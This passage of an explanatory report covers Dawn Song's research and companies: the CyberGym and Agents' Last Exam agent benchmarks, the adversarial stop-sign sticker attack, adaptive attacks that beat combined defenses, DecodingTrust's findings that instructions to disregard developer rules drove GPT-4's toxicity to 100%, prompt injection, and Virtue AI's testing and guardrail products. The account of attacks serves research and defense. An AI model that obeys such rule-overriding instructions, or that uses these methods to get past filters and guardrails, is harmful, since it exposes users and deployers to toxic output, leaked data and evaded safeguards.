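The center's first large course was on decentralized finance (DeFi), financial services that run on blockchains. By early 2022 it had enrolled thousands of students from more than 30 countries. Song also co-hosted a series of interviews for the course. Berkeley RDI's *The Future of DeFi Fireside Chats* describes the center's subject as "decentralization and web3" (web3 refers to internet services built on blockchains). A separate programme, the Berkeley Blockchain Xcelerator, supported start-ups without taking a stake in them. The Algorand money was for courses in blockchain and DeFi.

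The center took up AI in a series of summits on how AI could work with decentralized technology. The first, at Berkeley in August 2023, drew more than 1,000 people, and the second, in New York in 2024, drew more than 500. The center held the third in August 2025, just before it hosted a major academic conference on blockchains.

In the same year, Berkeley RDI held a summit on AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with many steps. More than 2,000 people attended. The center's online courses on agents have built a community of over 40,000 learners, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit*. By May 2026 the start-up programme had dropped "Blockchain" from its name. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) announced the programme's spring cohort alongside the results of a competition for agents. The next agent summit, that August, drew about 5,000 people in person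 and 100,000 online, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026).

The Responsible Decentralized Intelligence Foundation, which is separate from the center, co-hosted the 2026 summit. The PyTorch Foundation, which supports widely used AI software, lists itself as a gold sponsor in *AgenticAI Summit 2026*. The center's largest events are now about AI agents, though it has kept "decentralized" in its name.

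### CyberGym

Song's research at Berkeley now also covers agents. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce known security flaws in real software. The benchmark contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, all found by an automated testing service that Google runs.

In the main task, an agent gets the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The team runs this input on both the unrepaired and repaired programs, with tools that detect memory errors. The agent succeeds only if the unrepaired program crashes and the repaired one does not. In harder variants the agent gets only the code, and in easier ones it may also get the repair itself and a trace of the crash.

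The best combinations succeeded about 20% of the time in 2025. GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when the team turned on extended reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 17.9% without it. Models trained specifically for software engineering scored 2% or less. The agents also found 34 previously unreported flaws and 18 incomplete earlier repairs.

Those success rates are now old. Anthropic and the Chinese developers of the Kimi and GLM models have since used CyberGym in their reports on new models. The scores may not be directly comparable. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the original paper's results cover a sample of 300 tasks, while Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview model on all 1,507 in April 2026. The benchmark also covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs.

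*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark, tests more of the process by requiring agents to discover a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it. It includes 920 flaws from 139 projects.

### Agents' Last Exam

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of testing to professional work. They worked with more than 250 experts to assemble 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including finance, law and manufacturing. The experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. One task is to rebuild an existing computer game in a particular design program. The team keeps about 90% of the tasks private so that developers can't train their models on them.

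An agent works on a virtual computer with the relevant software and must produce a finished file, which a script usually compares with a hidden reference. Many tasks have a basic requirement, such as that a machine tool's path must not cause a collision, and an agent that fails it scores zero regardless of the rest of its work.

The table gives the percentage of public tasks that some of the tested agents completed in full. The hardest group has 38 tasks, so 2.6% means one task.

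| Agent and model | Easiest group | Broad group | Hardest group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Grok CLI, Grok 4.3 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

These results cover models available by June 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The pass rates also understate how much the agents got done. Codex earned an average of 64.7% of the available credit on the easiest group of tasks but completed only 38.1% of them in full. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. The agents often wrote improvised scripts instead of using the professional software the task called for.

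The Tianqiao & Chrissy Chen Institute and two AI companies, Snorkel AI and UniPat AI, supported the work with money and credits. Sun and colleagues do not list any Oasis organization among their funders.

Song is an author of all three benchmark papers, but the other Oasis Labs founders and the other Ekiden researchers who gave Oasis Labs as an affiliation are not. All six CyberGym authors list UC Berkeley as their only affiliation. Some of the many contributors to Agents' Last Exam may have had a connection with Oasis, since author lists do not record past jobs or consulting work. However, there is no evidence that the company was involved in either benchmark.

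## Adversarial examples, DecodingTrust and Virtue AI

Oasis Labs' known products protect data, and none of them tests how well an AI model withstands attack. Virtue AI, which Song co-founded in 2024, sells that kind of testing, so her research on attacking AI models appears to have reached the market through Virtue AI rather than Oasis Labs. The research ran from image classifiers in 2017 to chatbots in 2023, and Bo Li, another founder of Virtue AI, worked with Song on both.

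Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, have a simple formal definition. Suppose a classifier f correctly gives an input x the label y. A change d turns x into an adversarial example if

‖d‖ ≤ r and f(x + d) ≠ y

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and r is the largest size that still counts as small. For an image, a common measure of size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, y*, so the second condition becomes f(x + d) = y*.

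An attacker who has a copy of the model can find d by a method much like training. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image in small steps that make the wrong answer more likely, with a penalty for large changes.

### The altered stop signs

Early attacks changed the pixels of a digital image. Real objects are harder to attack because the camera's distance and angle vary, it may not register very faint changes, and the attacker can't alter the background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed an attack for these conditions and tried it on road signs. Li and Song, both then at Berkeley, were among the nine authors.

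The attack searches for a single change d that minimizes

λ‖M·d‖ + P(d) + average over photos xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d)), y*)

M is a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and λ sets how much the size of the change counts. P penalizes colors that a printer can't reproduce. J measures how far the classifier is from giving the attacker's chosen answer, and Tᵢ moves and rotates the change to fit the sign in each photo. The averaging matters most because it requires the change to work in photos taken at different distances and angles and in different light.

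The team first ran the search with a mask covering the whole sign to find where changes had the most effect, then ran it again with small patches in those places. They shaped the stickers to look like graffiti, which people expect to see on road signs and ignore.

They trained two classifiers, one on American road signs (91% accurate on its test set) and one mainly on German signs (95.7%). For the stationary tests, they photographed the altered signs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the moving tests, they drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a smartphone, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier classified the altered sign as the attacker's chosen speed limit and also recognized an unaltered stop sign under the same conditions.

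| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti lettering | American | 66.7% | no result |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

A single sticker also made Inception-v3, a standard classifier built by others, label a microwave as a phone in 90% of photos.

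Some of these attacks succeeded only narrowly. From one position, the American classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 37% and "stop" 31%. The team had full access to both classifiers and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped more or less at random, the abstract stickers produced the chosen answer 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, though both classifiers still gave a wrong answer at least 90% of the time.

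A self-driving car also has to find the sign in a wider scene, which is the job of an object detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that the altered signs didn't fool such detectors, using data that Eykholt, Li, Song and their co-authors had shared. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack did fool detectors, including YOLO. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, accepts that the original signs posed no danger to detectors, which are more common than classifiers in autonomous vehicles, and that other attacks on detectors work. The stickers showed that ordinary variation in distance and angle doesn't protect a classifier, but not that a real car would miss a stop sign.

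### Combining weak defenses

By 2017 researchers had proposed many defenses against adversarial examples and broken most of them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017), which Song co-authored, tested whether several weak defenses could be combined into a strong one. Warren He, the first author, later worked on Ekiden.

The team distinguished static attackers, who don't know that a defense exists, from adaptive attackers, who know exactly how it works and plan around it. Many defenses had looked effective only because their inventors tested them against static attackers.

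One of these, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colors and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Its inventors had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on handwritten digits against static attackers. An adaptive attack by He and colleagues beat it on every image they tried. On the digits, the attack needed changes 23% larger than color reduction alone would have required. On small color photographs, smaller changes were enough.

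The team then attacked a group of specialist classifiers, each trained on a different subset of the digits, which voted together with a general classifier. This defense also failed on every image, although the changes had to be 81% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. Last, the team combined three detectors that different researchers had designed separately. The average size of the change needed rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see. The detectors shared weaknesses, and images built to fool either one of two detectors also fooled the third more than 90% of the time.

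*ATHENA* (2020) was more hopeful, arguing that two or three defenses are too few to stop every attack but that a large and varied collection can make up for its members' weaknesses. It trains many classifiers on differently transformed images and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. Size alone can't be enough, though, since the specialist group that He's team defeated already had 21 classifiers.

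These older results come from small image classifiers and don't show how well a current vision model would resist attack. Adversarial attacks remain a problem for language models. According to Leiphone's *独家解读丨为什么是 Virtue AI？*, a favorable Chinese profile of Li and her company from July 2026, product teams may face prompt injection every day. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. The profile also argues that no test before release can cover every real situation. Virtue AI has an interest in that argument because it sells protection after release, but the 2017 results support it.

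### DecodingTrust

Li had moved to the University of Illinois by 2023, when she and Song worked together on a much broader study, *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). *DecodingTrust* tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Their co-author Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford later became another founder of Virtue AI.

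| Dimension | What the models had to do | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continue a piece of text | Low under ordinary instructions, very high under misleading ones |
| Stereotype bias | Agree or disagree with stereotypes | Little bias on most topics, but misleading instructions produced it, more often in GPT-4 |
| Adversarial robustness | Classify text with small hostile edits | GPT-4 did better on the standard test, but new attacks beat both |
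| Out-of-distribution robustness | Handle unusual styles and recent events | GPT-4 did better |
| Adversarial demonstrations | Learn from misleading examples in the prompt | Planted triggers misled GPT-4 more, accidental patterns GPT-3.5 |
| Privacy | Keep personal information confidential | Both leaked, but GPT-4 usually protected personal details better |
| Machine ethics | Recognize immoral actions | Misleading prompts worked better on GPT-4 |
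| Fairness | Make predictions about different groups | GPT-4 was more accurate on balanced data but less fair on unbalanced data |

The toxicity tests gave the starkest results. Each model continued each prompt 25 times, and an automated tool rated the continuations. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. GPT-3 is an older model that, unlike later ones, was not trained to follow instructions and avoid offensive text.

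| Model and instructions | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (largest version) | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4, ordinary | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5, misleading | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4, misleading | 100% | 100% |

The misleading instructions told the model, in effect, to disregard its developer's rules. They eliminated the benefit of the safety training and made both models more toxic than GPT-3 on harmless prompts. Because both models' toxicity rates were close to 100%, a better comparison is the toxicity of the worst of the 25 continuations, scored from 0 to 1. On harmless prompts, this score averaged 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-3.5.

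Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 because it follows instructions more precisely, including bad ones. They did not isolate the cause, but this explanation fits much of the pattern. GPT-4 was more vulnerable when an attacker told it to misbehave, and less vulnerable on the standard test of adversarial word changes, which contain no instructions. The team also knew of concerns that GPT-3.5 was only weakly influenced by system messages, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's role, so some of its apparent resistance may have come from not following them.

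The privacy tests used the Enron emails, as "The Secret Sharer" had, but with commercial models whose training data was undisclosed. The models produced real Enron addresses, so OpenAI had very likely trained them on the emails. Giving a model the email domain and a few example pairs of names and addresses made extraction up to 100 times more accurate than when the domain was unknown.

Both models usually protected social security numbers that came up in conversation, but they revealed every type of personal information after seeing examples of such leaks. Their responses also depended on wording, as they would reveal something they had received "confidentially" but not something they had received "in confidence".

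### What a trust score leaves out

*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a retrospective on a series of workshops about trustworthy language technology, counts DecodingTrust among the first broad evaluations of commercial language models. It also describes such benchmarks as snapshots. OpenAI kept changing its models, and a March 2023 model's score doesn't show how a later one would perform. Wang and colleagues had fixed the model versions so that others could reproduce the results. They also made the benchmark public so that others could test newer models, which answers the criticism only if people keep running the tests.

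Another weakness is that average scores can hide how much results depend on test conditions. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but often less trustworthy under attack. A single combined score would hide this difference, which is the study's most useful finding. Scoring each dimension separately helps, but even within the toxicity dimension, results ranged from 0.3% to 100% depending on the instructions.

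A benchmark of this kind also tests the model by itself. According to Leiphone, Li believes public test scores can't establish whether a system is trustworthy, because so much depends on what data it can reach, which tools it can use, and whether it leaves a record of its actions. Li was a lead author on DecodingTrust, so this is a significant concession, though by then she was also selling products that cover these areas.

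TrustLLM, the nearest successor, added truthfulness, transparency and accountability in 2024 and covered more than a dozen models. Testing has since moved towards agents, as in Song's CyberGym. An agent can delete a file or send an email, so a test has to check what the agent does as well as what it writes.

### Song's argument about attackers

In a short talk in October 2024, *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*, Song (2024) urged people who deploy AI to consider the presence of attackers. She did not explain why, but her papers suggest a good reason. An ordinary test estimates how often a model fails when nobody is trying to make it fail, while an attacker looks for failures. The American sign classifier recognized every unaltered stop sign in its tests and missed every one covered by the poster. GPT-4's 0.3% rate on harmless prompts was equally poor evidence of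 how it would behave under hostile instructions.

A successful attack isn't necessarily a serious danger. In the same talk, Song recommended judging AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. The stop signs look less alarming by that measure, since a vandal could take a sign down. An agent with access to someone's mailbox supports her argument better, because a stranger who couldn't otherwise get into the mailbox might do so by sending an email.

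She also wanted regulation to standardize what developers disclose about their systems, better testing for dangerous capabilities, and a way to report harmful incidents after release. She thought technical solutions alone would not be enough and society would have to become more resilient to attack.

### Virtue AI's products

Li, Song, Koyejo and a fourth researcher founded Virtue AI in 2024, and the company raised $30 million the next year. It sold two main kinds of product, automated testing and runtime guardrails. The testing tool attacks a customer's AI system with more than 100 proprietary algorithms to find weaknesses, according to Kovacs in *Fortinet Acquires AI Security Company Virtue AI*. For agents, it simulates dozens of business settings and examines how the agent uses tools and carries out multi-step tasks. After release, the guardrails check a system's inputs and outputs in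 text, code, images, audio and video, and they can block an agent's unsafe actions.

The testing tool closely resembles DecodingTrust. Wang and colleagues wrote 33 misleading system prompts by hand, but they also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generate difficult prompts, which was already a form of automated attack. SecurityBrief UK reported that the company's tests cover more than 1,000 risk categories and that customers can repeat them after a model changes. Repeated testing is a practical answer to the complaint that benchmarks only measure a model at one point in time.

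The research gives less support to guardrails. They are filters, and the 2017 work on defenses mainly showed that a combination of filters can fail completely against an attacker who knows how they work. Guardrails still have some value because many attackers are neither skilled nor well informed. But a customer should ask how a guardrail performs against an adaptive attacker, and published descriptions of the products don't include this information.

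Leiphone reports that Li and her team set out to turn the safety problems they had studied into products that companies could deploy. Their expertise and general approach therefore probably reached the market through Virtue AI, but it is unproven that specific methods did. The report doesn't connect any particular product to DecodingTrust or the stop-sign attack, and outsiders can't compare the company's attack algorithms with the published ones because they are proprietary.

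Oasis Labs used enclaves and secure multi-party computation to protect data from whoever runs the computation, while Virtue AI's tools protect an AI system from people who send it hostile inputs. The two overlap where a system might reveal personal information. PrivateSQL, the Oasis Labs database product, has the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. A guardrail has no such guarantee and must recognize a secret to block it, but it can protect a chatbot trained without any privacy protection. Virtue AI is not known to have used any Oasis technology. Warren He and Jernej Kos of Oasis had both worked on adversarial examples, but the company's products show no visible sign of that research.

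### Meta and Fortinet in 2026

Meta was a customer of Virtue AI before it hired the company's founders. It had also worked with Oasis Labs on the 2022 race survey, but there is no sign that one relationship led to the other.

On June 25, 2026, Li, Song, Koyejo and other Virtue AI staff were moving to Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to an internal post seen by Axios (*Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026). Song became a vice president of AI research. She and Li were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at the lab, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who heads Meta's fundamental research group. Leiphone attributes Meta's interest to its plans for personalized agents, which would act on users' behalf and so need much stricter security than a chatbot.

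Fortinet, a large cybersecurity company, bought Virtue AI and its technology after Meta had hired the three founders and some of the staff. Cooley, the law firm that advised Virtue AI, treats the hiring and the sale as separate deals. Fortinet announced the purchase in August, apparently on Monday the 17th, and Bushell-Embling (2026) covered it that Wednesday in *Fortinet buys Virtue AI to bolster AI security portfolio*. Fortinet did not disclose the price but called it immaterial to its business.

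The Meta arrangement lasted just over three months. On October 2, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Gold that the company was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI because the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". He blamed clashing work styles, in Gold's paraphrase, and said the lab remained focused on AI safety. No fuller explanation has come out.

Stone's statement covers the Virtue AI hires as a group, which on a plain reading includes Song. The Korean article *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026), which drew on Gold's story, named Li, Song and Koyejo as the people Meta had recruited in June but did not confirm each departure separately. It also described Song as a Berkeley professor and co-director of Berkeley RDI, which are her known current positions. She has no known new post in industry.
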